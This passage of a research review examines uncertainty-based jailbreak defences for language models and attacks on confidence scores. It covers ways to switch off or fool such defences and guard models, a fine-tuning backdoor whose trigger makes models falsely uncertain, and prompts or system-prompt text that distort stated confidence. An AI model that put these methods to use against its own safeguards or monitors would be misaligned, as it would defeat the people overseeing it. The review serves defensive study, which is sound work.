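| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 92% | 5% | 4% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 97.8% | 92.2% | 96.2% | 98.7% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
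| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.70 | 6.63 | 6.68 | 6.38 | 6.12 | 6.07 |

Both defences stop nearly all of these attacks. LightDefense's main advantage over SafeDecoding is that it refuses fewer safe prompts, about 10 fewer of the 250 on Vicuna. It also refuses about two more of the 200 unsafe prompts. On MT-Bench with Llama 2, LightDefense scores 6.07, slightly lower than SafeDecoding, although Xu and colleagues also reported 6.07 for SafeDecoding.

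Most of the figures for the older defences, including the timings, are identical to those Xu and colleagues had already published, so Yang and colleagues probably reused them. This makes the harmfulness grades hard to compare, because Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to assign them, whereas Yang and colleagues describe using a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

The 92% for undefended Vicuna would be surprising if the unsafe prompts were plain requests. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Vicuna complied with only 8% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench and 17% of those from HEx-PHI. Yang and colleagues may have added jailbreaks to the prompts, or the prompts themselves may explain the difference.

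Both models are old, so the results don't show how LightDefense would perform on current ones, particularly reasoning models.

### Why uncertainty falls in one study and rises in others

LightDefense treats low uncertainty as a sign that a query is harmful. Yang and colleagues support this with a correlation of −0.86 between the uncertainty score and harmfulness across a set of queries. A defence based on SENTRY's results would instead treat high uncertainty as suspicious, but the two studies measured different things.

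| | LightDefense | SENTRY | Steindl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How much answers to altered prompts differ | Weighted surprisal of the first ten tokens | Entropy over whole answers |
| Harm | Toxicity score of the query | Whether the prompt has a jailbreak | Whether a harmful request has been reworded |
| Prompts | Queries of varying harmfulness, number not given | 150, then 600 | Three requests, each in three versions |
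| Models | Not named for the correlation | Eight, with 3 to 13 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7B and 70B |
| Uncertainty as harm increases or under attack | Lower | Higher on six models | Higher |

The harm labels alone could explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues rated their queries with Google's Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a text is. It might score a crude insult higher than a polite role-play that asks for something dangerous. Liu and colleagues had people check the results of their own study because, as they point out, such classifiers are far from perfectly accurate. The correlation therefore shows that uncertainty falls as the wording gets more toxic, but not that it falls when a jailbreak succeeds.

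Refusals probably contribute as well, because a model that gives the same stock refusal to every version of a toxic request gets a low uncertainty score. In SENTRY's results, Llama 2's refusals also scored well below its answers to harmless requests. If many of the toxic queries were plain requests that the model refused, both studies could be right. Yang and colleagues don't report how many the model refused, so this explanation is untested.

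The choice of model may matter too. Unlike the other models in the SENTRY tests, Vicuna didn't become more uncertain under attack, so a correlation measured on Vicuna would fit those results. A correlation measured on Llama 2 would be harder to reconcile, because both entropy studies found a clear rise in that model's uncertainty.

The two kinds of score can also rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose a model writes a short story with a typical token probability of 0.80 and a set of jailbroken instructions with a typical probability of 0.50. The instructions have the higher surprisal, 0.69 compared with 0.22. But if altered prompts produce very different stories and nearly the same instructions, the story has the higher uncertainty by LightDefense's measure. The conflict could therefore come from the difference between the scores, though this hypothetical example doesn't establish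 that it does.

Yang and colleagues suggest another explanation but don't test it. Harmful queries may use specific, unambiguous language that leaves the model less uncertain. To settle the question, researchers would need to compute both scores on the same models and prompts, with separate labels for toxicity, the presence of a jailbreak and whether the model complied.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* that token entropy is a poor indicator of harm in reasoning models. Average entropy was 1.451 just before harmful segments of a model's reasoning and 1.482 just before safe ones. It was lowest, at 1.296, just before segments in which the model questioned whether the request was acceptable. They conclude that low entropy shows that a model has committed to a line of reasoning, whether safe or harmful.

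### When the score is wrongly high

LightDefense sets its strength to zero whenever the uncertainty score is above the threshold. If a harmful prompt wrongly gets a high score, the model answers it without LightDefense's protection.

This could easily happen with a jailbreak that only partly works. Suppose the model refuses some versions of a prompt and answers others. Two refusals, or two compliant answers, have a similarity of 0.7, and a refusal and a compliant answer have a similarity of zero. If the model refuses each version independently with probability r, the expected uncertainty is:

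U = 1 − 0.7 × [r² + (1 − r)²]

| Probability of refusal | Uncertainty | Strength of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 5.3 |

The defence is strong when the model would almost always refuse or almost always comply, but it is absent when the model is evenly split, which is when a small push towards refusal would help most. The numbers in this example are invented, and the defence would switch off at a different point if compliant answers were less similar to each other. But real models can be inconsistent across paraphrases. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) warns that a model with a seemingly strong defence can still make contradictory decisions on near-equivalent safe prompts.

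Altering the prompt can also break an attack. Unreadable strings like GCG's may stop working when paraphrased, so the model would comply with the original prompt but refuse the altered versions. This too would raise the score and switch the defence off. GCG's 0% success rate against LightDefense suggests that this wasn't a common problem in the tests, but a developer would need to check for it with other attacks.

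### Later defences with other triggers

More recent defences still adjust probabilities or the model's internal computation, but most of them decide when to intervene in other ways. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, build directly on SafeDecoding. Their method, NGSD, uses a small model from the same family as the expert, trained with the examples of recovery from harmful openings that Qi and colleagues developed. At every token, it measures how far the two models disagree:

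I = ½ × Σ |p(x) − p_expert(x)|, over all tokens x

The disagreement is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. NGSD adds it to a running total that decays at each step, and intervenes when the total passes a threshold. Because the check continues throughout the answer, it could catch a model that refuses and then complies, which SafeDecoding can't do after its second token.

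The strength of the intervention, α, depends on the model's own assessment of the prompt. Before answering, the model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity and for three other kinds of risk. NGSD averages the severity rating with the mean of the two highest other ratings. The final score is this average or the severity rating, whichever is larger. For example, a severity of 4 with other ratings of 9, 8 and 2 gives a score of 6.25. If the score is above 5, α is 0.9. Otherwise, it is 0.1.

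In the SafeDecoding example, an α of 0.9 lowers "Sure" from 0.90 to 0.18 and raises "I" from 0.05 to 0.725, so the model refuses. An α of 0.1 leaves "Sure" at 0.82, and the model complies. A jailbreak that gets the model to rate the prompt as low-risk therefore nearly disables this defence too. *DoubtProbe* (2026) criticises defences like SafeDecoding more broadly for still depending on a signal from the model's behaviour during generation.

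Shen and colleagues report that NGSD does better on average than other defences that follow SafeDecoding. They also found that Qwen3-8B was already so safe under several attacks that a defence could add little. In the tests for *TERM*, however, Qwen3-8B without a defence blocked only 10% of one type of attack, although it averaged 67% across seven types.

For reasoning models, Kim and colleagues developed SafeRemind, which adds a short safety reminder to the model's reasoning when token entropy is low at the end of a line. Like LightDefense, it acts when the model is confident, but it only prompts the model to reconsider and doesn't assume that the request is harmful. On a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, SafeRemind raised the share of answers that a guard model rated safe from 53% to 90% on one benchmark of harmful requests. SafeInfer, an older defence that subtracts the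 token scores of an unsafe model, reached 66%. When a newer guard model rated the answers, SafeInfer didn't improve safety on this benchmark, while SafeRemind raised the share from 73% to 92%.

TERM intervenes when uncertainty rises, the opposite of LightDefense's rule. It measures uncertainty by attention entropy, which it compares with the model's attention while reading the same prompt. Without that comparison, TERM still blocked 94% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but refused 77.8% of harmless requests, up from 1.4%. An absolute threshold for this kind of entropy would therefore be almost useless, and LightDefense's fixed threshold of 0.6 could have a similar problem on prompts unlike those in its tests.

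The same tests included two older defences that adjust token probabilities, ROSE and Self-CD. The table gives the average share of attacks that each model blocked.

| Model | No defence | ROSE | Self-CD | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 79.9% | 55.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 45.0% | 37.6% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 50.9% | 31.6% | 89.3% |

ROSE doubled the share on Llama but barely changed it on Qwen, where Self-CD made it slightly worse. A defence that works well on one or two models may therefore do little on another, which is a reason for caution about LightDefense's results. TERM's results come from its developers, who leave testing against attacks designed to evade it to future work. *TrajGuard* (2026) moves further from token probabilities by tracking the model's hidden states during generation.

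## Attacks aimed at the confidence score itself

An attacker can also target the confidence score instead of the refusal, and errors in either direction could help them. SENTRY flags answers with high uncertainty, so someone trying to evade it would want to lower the measured uncertainty. LightDefense switches off when uncertainty is high, so an attacker would want to raise it. Falsely high uncertainty can also do harm by itself if it makes people distrust correct answers or sends so many of them to human reviewers that the system becomes useless.

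Researchers have attacked confidence scores through a model's training and its prompts. All the language-model experiments below used ordinary questions that the models would answer without a jailbreak, so they show how fragile the scores are, but not what happens to the score of a jailbroken answer.

### Changing a classifier's confidence without changing its answer

Image classifiers offer the simplest version of the problem. They give a probability to each possible label and report the most probable one. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made small changes to images that altered this probability but left the predicted label the same. Suppose a classifier gives an image the label k, and x̃ is the altered image. To lower the confidence, the attack shrinks the lead of k over its closest rival. To raise it, the attack shrinks the distance between the probability of k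 and 1:

Lowering: minimise p_k(x̃) − max p_j(x̃), over all other labels j

Raising: minimise 1 − p_k(x̃)

In both cases k must remain the most probable label, and the change to the image must stay within a fixed limit.

The worst case combines the two by raising confidence on every wrong prediction and lowering it on every right one. If a classifier with K labels has accuracy q, its wrong predictions can reach a confidence of 1, which is a gap of 1 from their accuracy of zero. Its right predictions can fall to just above 1/K, a gap of 1 − 1/K. The largest possible ECE is therefore:

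(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

With 88.1% accuracy and 100 labels, this is 0.991. The table gives results for two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of images with 100 labels. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 88.1% accuracy, and ViT is an attention-based network with 93.5% accuracy. The attacker could only submit images and read the probabilities.

| Attack | ResNet-50, average confidence | ResNet-50, ECE | ViT, average confidence | ViT, ECE |
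|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Lower confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Raise confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Worst case | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random target for each image | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

The worst case fell short of its theoretical maximum because the researchers limited how long the attack ran. The worst case also requires the attacker to know which predictions are wrong, and an attacker may not have the correct labels for new images.

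An attack that raised ViT's confidence improved its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.064 to 0.043. The classifier had been underconfident, with an average confidence of 88.2% and an accuracy of 93.5%, so the attack brought the two closer together. But ECE doesn't measure how well a confidence score distinguishes wrong predictions from correct ones, so a developer who monitored only ECE could mistake such an attack for an improvement.

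Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For images on which ResNet-50 had a confidence of about 90%, a reduction of 10 percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, while an increase of the same size took 36.5. The figures for ViT were 20 and 884. Softmax probably accounts for part of the difference, because with two labels, going from 0.90 to 0.99 requires about three times as large a change in the raw scores as going from 0.90 to 0.80.

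Attacks that change the confidence score but keep the label are hard to detect. Three detectors that Obadinma and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 against the ordinary version of the attack, which changes the label, but 0.52 to 0.78 against the version that only raises confidence.

### A backdoor that makes a language model doubtful

The survey cites only one study for its claim about jailbreaks, by Zeng and colleagues, who attacked language models through fine-tuning. They used multiple-choice questions with six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". The model assigns a probability to each option's letter, so a single next-token distribution provides both the answer and its uncertainty.

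The researchers fine-tuned each model on 2,000 questions, half of which contained a trigger. The loss had two parts, with λ setting the balance between them:

Loss = λ × KL(target ‖ p with trigger) + cross-entropy on the model's original answers

The target in the first part is the uniform distribution, so minimising this part teaches the model to give each of the six options a probability of 1/6 whenever it sees the trigger. The second part rewards the model for giving the answers it gave before the attack, so that it behaves normally on questions without the trigger.

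An invented example shows the intended effect. The maximum entropy for six options is log 6, or 1.79.

| | Top option | Other five options | Entropy | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger | 0.80 | 0.10, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| With trigger | 0.20 | 0.16 each | 1.79 | 0.004 |

The same option is still the most probable, but only by a small margin. An exactly uniform distribution would have no top option, so in their code Zeng and colleagues gave the right answer slightly more probability than the others. The answer is sure to stay the same only if the software always takes the most probable option. If it samples at random, the model in the example gives its top answer 20% of the time with the trigger, compared with 80% without it.

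The researchers tried three kinds of trigger: a short inserted text, a slight rewording of the prompt, and a change in its literary style. They tested the models on a type of task that was not in the fine-tuning data. They also tested the inserted text with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and on four-option biomedical questions.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
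| Success, inserted text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Success, rewording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Success, change of style | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Success, inserted text and step-by-step prompt | 100% | 100% | 76.8% | 95.6% |
| Success, inserted text on biomedical questions | 100% | 98.7% | 57.2% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy without and with inserted text | 62.6%, 64.2% | 60.0%, 53.2% | 74.6%, 63.4% | 73.8%, 76.8% |
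| Accuracy without and with inserted text, biomedical | 62.8%, 59.4% | 63.8%, 49.0% | 46.5%, 44.4% | 60.9%, 57.3% |

The attack sometimes changed the top answer, which it was designed to leave alone. Mistral lost 11 percentage points of accuracy with the inserted text, and Qwen lost almost 15 on the biomedical questions. Yi gained 3 points, so some of its answers changed too. Such changes can be expected when the top option's lead is so small that a slight error in training can reverse the order. A sudden drop in accuracy also makes the attack easier to notice.

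### What the success rates measure

Zeng and colleagues used two tests for a rise in uncertainty and reported the lower success rate. In the first, the attack succeeded if the entropy was higher with the trigger than without it. The second used conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to include the right one with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty.

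To build these sets, one first takes n questions with known answers and gives each a score that is high when the model thought the right answer improbable:

s = 1 − p(right answer)

With a tolerated error rate of α, the threshold q̂ is the score that a share of about (n + 1)(1 − α)/n of these questions don't exceed. The prediction set for a new question contains every option y that meets the same threshold:

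Prediction set = all y for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q̂

If q̂ is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. In the example above, the set contains one option without the trigger and all six with it. Zeng and colleagues also used a second scoring rule, which adds up the probabilities of all options that are at least as likely as the right one. The attack succeeded on the conformal test if the attacked model's set was larger than the original model's.

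These criteria are weak. Suppose the top option falls from 0.90 to 0.89 and the other five share the rest equally. The entropy rises only from 0.49 to 0.52, but this counts as a success on the entropy test. One extra option in the prediction set is enough for the conformal test. A success rate of 100% therefore shows that the trigger raised uncertainty reliably, but not necessarily by much. The low rates are also hard to interpret. A meaningless change to a prompt would raise the entropy on about half the questions by chance, so on that test Mistral's 57.2% on biomedical questions would be close to no effect.

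In all these experiments, the attack creates false doubt. A system that abstains when it is uncertain would stop answering whenever the trigger appeared, even though most of its answers could still be right. To create false confidence, an attacker would have to train the model toward a target that puts nearly all the probability on one option. The loss function allows this, but Zeng and colleagues tested only a uniform target. The attack also requires control of fine-tuning, so the most realistic risk is that someone publishes a fine-tuned model with the backdoor already in it.

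### Three attempts to remove the backdoor

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences on Mistral 7B with the text trigger.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| Removing tokens that raise the prompt's perplexity | 98% |
| Pruning the 20% of parameters closest to zero | 76.8% |

Further fine-tuning probably failed because clean questions don't contain the trigger. The model already behaved normally on them, so training on them would have done little to change its response to the trigger.

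The second defence, ONION, uses a small language model to find tokens that make the prompt less predictable and deletes them. It should work best against a trigger that is a strange word in an otherwise normal sentence. The trigger here was a short piece of readable text, and removing a few of its tokens hardly helped. Deleting tokens seems even less promising when the trigger is the style of the whole prompt.

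Pruning reduced the attack's success rate, but the attack still worked on about three quarters of the questions. Pruning can also damage a model's general ability, and the success rate doesn't show whether that happened here.

The weak criterion can also make a defence look worse than it is here. Even if further fine-tuning had removed 95% of the rise in entropy, the attack could still have a success rate of 100% on the entropy test. Comparing the average entropy before and after each defence would show whether the defence had made the backdoor less harmful.

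### Prompts that make wrong answers look as certain as right ones

An attacker who can only add text to the prompt has less control over the model but needs much less access. When Bakman and colleagues told models to answer confidently, many uncertainty methods got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They used one fixed instruction for Llama 3 8B, then ran an automated search for a more damaging instruction for GPT-4o-mini, meant to make the model confident when it was wrong and doubtful when it was right without changing its accuracy.

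A fixed prompt is written before anyone knows which answers will be wrong. The goal of the search was therefore a prompt that made the model sound certain about everything, which could still hide the difference between right and wrong answers. Each of the 15 rounds measured a new prompt's effect on accuracy and on three scores, using 150 trivia questions. One score was equivalent to mean surprisal, and the other two compared repeated answers. The researchers chose the prompt that damaged these scores most.

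They measured the damage by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one discards answers in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. The area under this curve shows how well the score finds errors:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A PRR of 0 means that discarding answers by their score works no better than discarding them at random, and a PRR of 1 means that every wrong answer is discarded before any right one.

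Scores that compare repeated answers held up better than scores that use token probabilities, even though the search targeted two of the first kind and only one of the second. Extra wording may be part of the reason, though Bakman and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.60 and a right one 0.95, and each answer is a single token. Their surprisals are 0.51 and 0.05, so the wrong answer stands out. If the prompt makes the model add ten emphatic words, each with a probability of 0.95, the mean surprisal becomes 0.09 for the wrong answer and stays at 0.05 for the right one. The difference shrinks from 0.46 to 0.04, and small variations in the wording could easily hide it. Repeated samples would still disagree where the model gave the wrong year, because the added words don't change that year's probability.

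PRR depends only on how answers rank by uncertainty, so it stays the same if a prompt lowers the uncertainty of every answer by the same amount. But a system with a fixed uncertainty threshold may then accept answers it would have rejected before. The drop in PRR may therefore understate the risk to such a system.

### Whether combining scores would help

Since the attack affects some scores more than others, a combination might be more robust. Bakman and colleagues combined all the scores available for each model and compared the result with the best single score. They used 100 additional questions to put the scores on a common scale and fit any weights. The table gives the PRR.

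| | Llama 3 8B, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | Llama 3 8B, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Combining the scores helped, but not with every method. The simple average beat the best single score in only one of the four cases and was clearly worse in another. The linear model beat the best single score in three cases and matched it in the fourth. The best single score is a demanding baseline, because a developer wouldn't normally know in advance which score that would be.

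However, these results are for ordinary questions without an attack, so they don't show that a combination is more robust. Seven of the 19 scores use token probabilities, the type the searched prompt damaged most. A simple average would let these scores worsen the result, while a linear model would use weights learned from unattacked answers. A developer who expects attacks could give more weight to agreement between samples, but would need to test the combination on attacked prompts.

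Averaging confidence scores doesn't necessarily cancel out an attack. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the probabilities of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT, and attacked the pair with altered images. The average confidence still fell from 0.92 to 0.71. However, their experiment combined two models rather than several scores from one model.

### Lowering a model's stated confidence

Verbalised confidence is easy to attack because anyone who can ask a model a question can also ask how sure it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, changed prompts to lower this figure while keeping their meaning roughly the same:

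Minimise confidence(x̃), subject to similarity(x, x̃) > τ

Here x is the original text, x̃ is the altered text, and τ is the minimum similarity. The researchers used medical questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They obtained confidence scores in four ways: with a direct answer, after step-by-step reasoning, for each reasoning step, and by averaging over several sampled answers.

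The first two rows of the table are averages across Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The drop is in percentage points and includes questions on which the attack had no effect.

| Model and change to the question | Average drop in confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Originally correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two smaller models, synonyms | 5.8 | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Two smaller models, random word changes | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% |
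| Llama 3 70B, typos in influential words | 4.2 | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, random word changes | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o, typos in influential words | 6.6 | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, random word changes | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% |

The average effect is modest but concentrated in a minority of questions. When an attack on one of the smaller models did lower its confidence, it did so by about 18 percentage points on average. Asking for confidence at each step made the models less confident before any attack and more vulnerable to attacks. In that setting, typos lowered Llama 3 8B's average confidence on the reasoning questions from 83.6% to 61.4%.

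Changes to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, lowered confidence more than changes to the question. Randomly changing words in the system prompt lowered confidence by an average of 11.2 points, even though the researchers tested only the two more robust ways of asking the model for its confidence. Changes to the system prompt could also matter more in practice, because a single change affects every user who asks a question afterwards.

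Obadinma and Zhu also searched for text that would lower confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. They call these attacks "jailbreak-based" because they adapted the search from jailbreak research, but the models weren't refusing anything. The table compares the average drops in confidence with those from random words related to uncertainty.

| Added text | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
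|---|---|---|
| Random words about uncertainty | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Optimised string of words | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| Optimised readable text | 3.4 | 6.7 |

The string of words caused the largest drop in any one setting, 29.5 points on Llama. Such large drops were rare, and neither method worked best on both models.

These attacks are designed to create false doubt. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks can also raise confidence, but have less room to do so because models already state high confidence. If a model's average is 94%, it can rise by only 6 points. Confidence has more room to rise when the model rates each step separately, since the average on two of the question sets was then only about 58% to 70%. An attacker also doesn't need to raise the average much, because raising the confidence of a few wrong answers from 60% to 95% could be enough to mislead the people who rely on them.

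Some of the attacks may have produced false confidence anyway, by changing right answers to wrong ones. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step about medical questions, random word changes altered 86.3% of its originally correct answers, but its average stated confidence fell only from 89.1% to 81.4%. Although these figures don't show the confidence of each changed answer, the drop is small enough that many of the new wrong answers probably came with high confidence.

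In a related test, the researchers removed words from questions one by one, in order of how much they affected the stated confidence. The average confidence stayed within 15 points of the original even when most of the question was missing, while the answers changed more and more often. By contrast, explicit instructions about how confident to be changed the stated confidence by very large amounts. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend more on how someone asks for it than on whether the question contains enough information to answer. Other researchers have tried to use this sensitivity to improve calibration with jailbreak-style prompts.

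### Defences that change the score themselves

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences against the optimised readable text on Llama 3 8B. Two of them try to break the attack by altering the prompt. One paraphrases the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to several copies of it. The table shows how far the average confidence moved from its value on the unattacked questions. An ideal defence would keep this change at zero in every column.

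| Questions and type of answer | Paraphrase, no attack | Paraphrase, attack | SmoothLLM, no attack | SmoothLLM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, direct | +24.8 | +15.3 | +14.4 | +7.1 |
| Reasoning, step by step | −1.4 | −1.7 | −5.8 | −8.9 |
| Misconceptions, direct | +1.6 | −7.2 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Misconceptions, step by step | −5.2 | −24.0 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| Medical, direct | −0.5 | −34.5 | −5.2 | −5.3 |
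| Medical, step by step | −7.9 | −11.0 | −11.4 | −10.2 |

Paraphrasing sometimes did more damage than the attack. Without a defence, the readable attack text never lowered Llama's average confidence by more than 13.6 points. With paraphrasing, average confidence on attacked prompts fell by 24.0 points in one setting and 34.5 in another. Paraphrasing also raised the average by 24.8 points on one set of unattacked questions. SmoothLLM caused smaller shifts in most cases, but it changed the stated confidence on at least 71.5% of unattacked prompts.

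Such defences make sense against jailbreaks, where the aim is to restore a refusal and small changes in confidence don't matter. Against attacks on the confidence score, the defence has to protect the score, and any change to the prompt can alter it.

The other two defences were a perplexity filter and LLM-Guard, a tool that screens prompts. In most cases, more than half of the prompts that had lowered the model's confidence got past both. The researchers chose readable text because it is harder to filter, so these defences might do better against the optimised strings of words.

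### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training addresses the problem more directly by training the model on attacked inputs. The usual version uses inputs that change the model's answer. Obadinma and colleagues adapted it to calibration in a method called Calibration Attack Adversarial Training. For each batch of images, the method uses the classifier's gradients to create altered versions that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted label, then trains the classifier only on those versions. The classifier should learn to give suitable confidence despite the alterations.

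They also proposed compression scaling, which adjusts the confidence after the classifier makes a prediction. It divides the range of confidence into bins and moves each one into a narrower, higher range. For example, if it moves the bin from 0.20–0.40 to 0.80–0.85, a confidence of 0.30 becomes 0.825. They based the method on the assumptions that an accurate classifier should usually be confident and that most of the harm comes from attacks that lower confidence. It doesn't expose attacks that raise confidence, and it would also hide real uncertainty about an unattacked image.

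The researchers used the worst-case attack to compare both methods with standard recalibration and existing forms of adversarial training. They conclude that defenses against calibration attacks still have significant limitations.

None of the three language-model studies tested adversarial training. A defender could train a model to give the same confidence with and without an instruction to sound certain, although it would be difficult to cover every wording of that instruction. This training would help little against a backdoor unless the defender knew the trigger, because the training examples would have to include it.

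The table compares the attacks by the access they require, the score they target, the error they are meant to cause and the best defence in each study.

| Study | Access needed | Score attacked | Direction of the error | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obadinma and colleagues | Ability to submit altered images and read the probabilities | Probability of an image classifier's label | False doubt or false confidence | Recalibration and adversarial training, with significant limitations |
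| Zeng and colleagues | Control of fine-tuning | Entropy and size of the prediction set | False doubt | Pruning, which cut the success rate from 100% to 76.8% |
| Bakman and colleagues | Ability to add text before the question | Up to 19 scores, with token probabilities worst affected in GPT-4o-mini | False confidence | None tested under attack, but scores based on repeated answers were more resistant |
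| Obadinma and Zhu | Ability to alter the question or the system prompt | Verbalised confidence | False doubt | None of the four tested was reliable |

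## Overconfident safety classifiers under jailbreaks

Many developers use a guard model to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Most recent guard models are language models, so their confidence also comes from token probabilities. A jailbreak can therefore make this confidence misleading too, by causing the guard model to label a harmful prompt or answer "safe" with high probability.

### How a guard model produces a confidence figure

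A guard model reads an instruction that describes the task, followed by the text to judge. It then writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". To get a confidence figure, the software takes the scores of the two verdict tokens and applies softmax to those two alone:

p(safe) = exp(z(safe)) / [exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe))]

Scores of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 0.95. The calculation ignores every other token, so if the full distribution gave "safe" a probability of 0.019 and "unsafe" 0.001, with the other 98% on tokens that aren't verdicts, the confidence would still be 0.95.

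Suppose a system blocks every prompt that the guard labels unsafe. It sends "safe" verdicts with a confidence below 0.90 to a human reviewer and lets the rest through. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 prompts are jailbreaks:

| Prompts | Number | Verdict | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | Safe | 0.98 | Let through |
| Harmless | 50 | Safe | 0.70 | Human review |
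| Jailbreak | 27 | Safe | 0.98 | Let through |
| Jailbreak | 3 | Safe | 0.70 | Human review |
| Jailbreak | 20 | Unsafe | 0.98 | Blocked |

The reviewers read 53 prompts and find three jailbreaks. The other 27 jailbreaks that the guard missed reach the model unreviewed. The ECE is 0.56 on the jailbreaks alone but only 0.02 over all 1,000 prompts, because harmless prompts dominate the average.

### Calibration with and without jailbreaks

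The main study of this problem is *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published at ICLR 2025. It tested nine open-weight guard models on 12 datasets. Six of the models can classify both prompts and answers, and the other three classify only answers.

The guard models were poorly calibrated even on ordinary benchmarks. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.144 to 0.285 for prompts and from 0.114 to 0.280 for answers. On one benchmark, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their verdicts with confidence above 0.90.

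To test jailbreaks, the researchers used HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the ECE for plain requests and for prompts produced by attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN. The last two columns give the ECE when the classifier judges an answer shown with either the plain request or the jailbreak prompt.

| Guard model | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Answers, plain request shown | Answers, jailbreak shown |
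|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.232 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.303 | 0.596 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.088 | 0.462 | 0.272 | 0.208 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.505 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 0.215 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.594 | 0.544 | 0.180 | 0.121 |
| WildGuard | 0.063 | 0.349 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.151 | 0.271 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.131 | 0.198 |
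| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.177 | 0.129 |
| Average | 0.372 | 0.508 | 0.198 | 0.203 |

Jailbreaks made calibration on prompts much worse for three guards, including the two that were best calibrated on plain requests. The original Llama Guard was already so badly calibrated that it barely changed, and both Aegis models became better calibrated. The plain and jailbreak prompts come from different parts of HarmBench, so the requests themselves could explain some of the difference. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the poor calibration, since the ECE of the three Llama Guard models was lowest on the longest jailbreak prompts.

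ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. A guard that correctly labels a jailbreak "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.60 adds to the ECE, and so does one that wrongly labels it "safe" with high confidence. On ordinary benchmarks, the Llama Guard models mostly erred towards "safe". Llama Guard 3 missed 43.3% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset and flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. Liu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the jailbreak prompts, so their results don't show how many of those prompts the guards confidently labeled "safe".

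The classifiers were more reliable when judging answers than prompts. Average ECE hardly differs between the two answer columns, which are the better-controlled comparison because they come from nearly the same set of answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak makes the prompt look very unusual but changes the answer less. A developer concerned about jailbreaks therefore has a reason to check the answer as well as the prompt.

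### Whose answers the guard is judging

The average for answers hides large differences between the models that wrote them. Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak set by answering model:

| Guard model | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.105, on Llama 2's answers | 0.494, on Solar's |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 0.030, on Qwen's | 0.301, on Solar's |
| WildGuard | 0.092, on Qwen's | 0.373, on Koala's |

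The researchers think training data is partly responsible, because Llama Guard was trained on answers from Llama models and Aegis on answers from Mistral. But each group has only 33 to 69 answers, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples, so the exact figures are unreliable.

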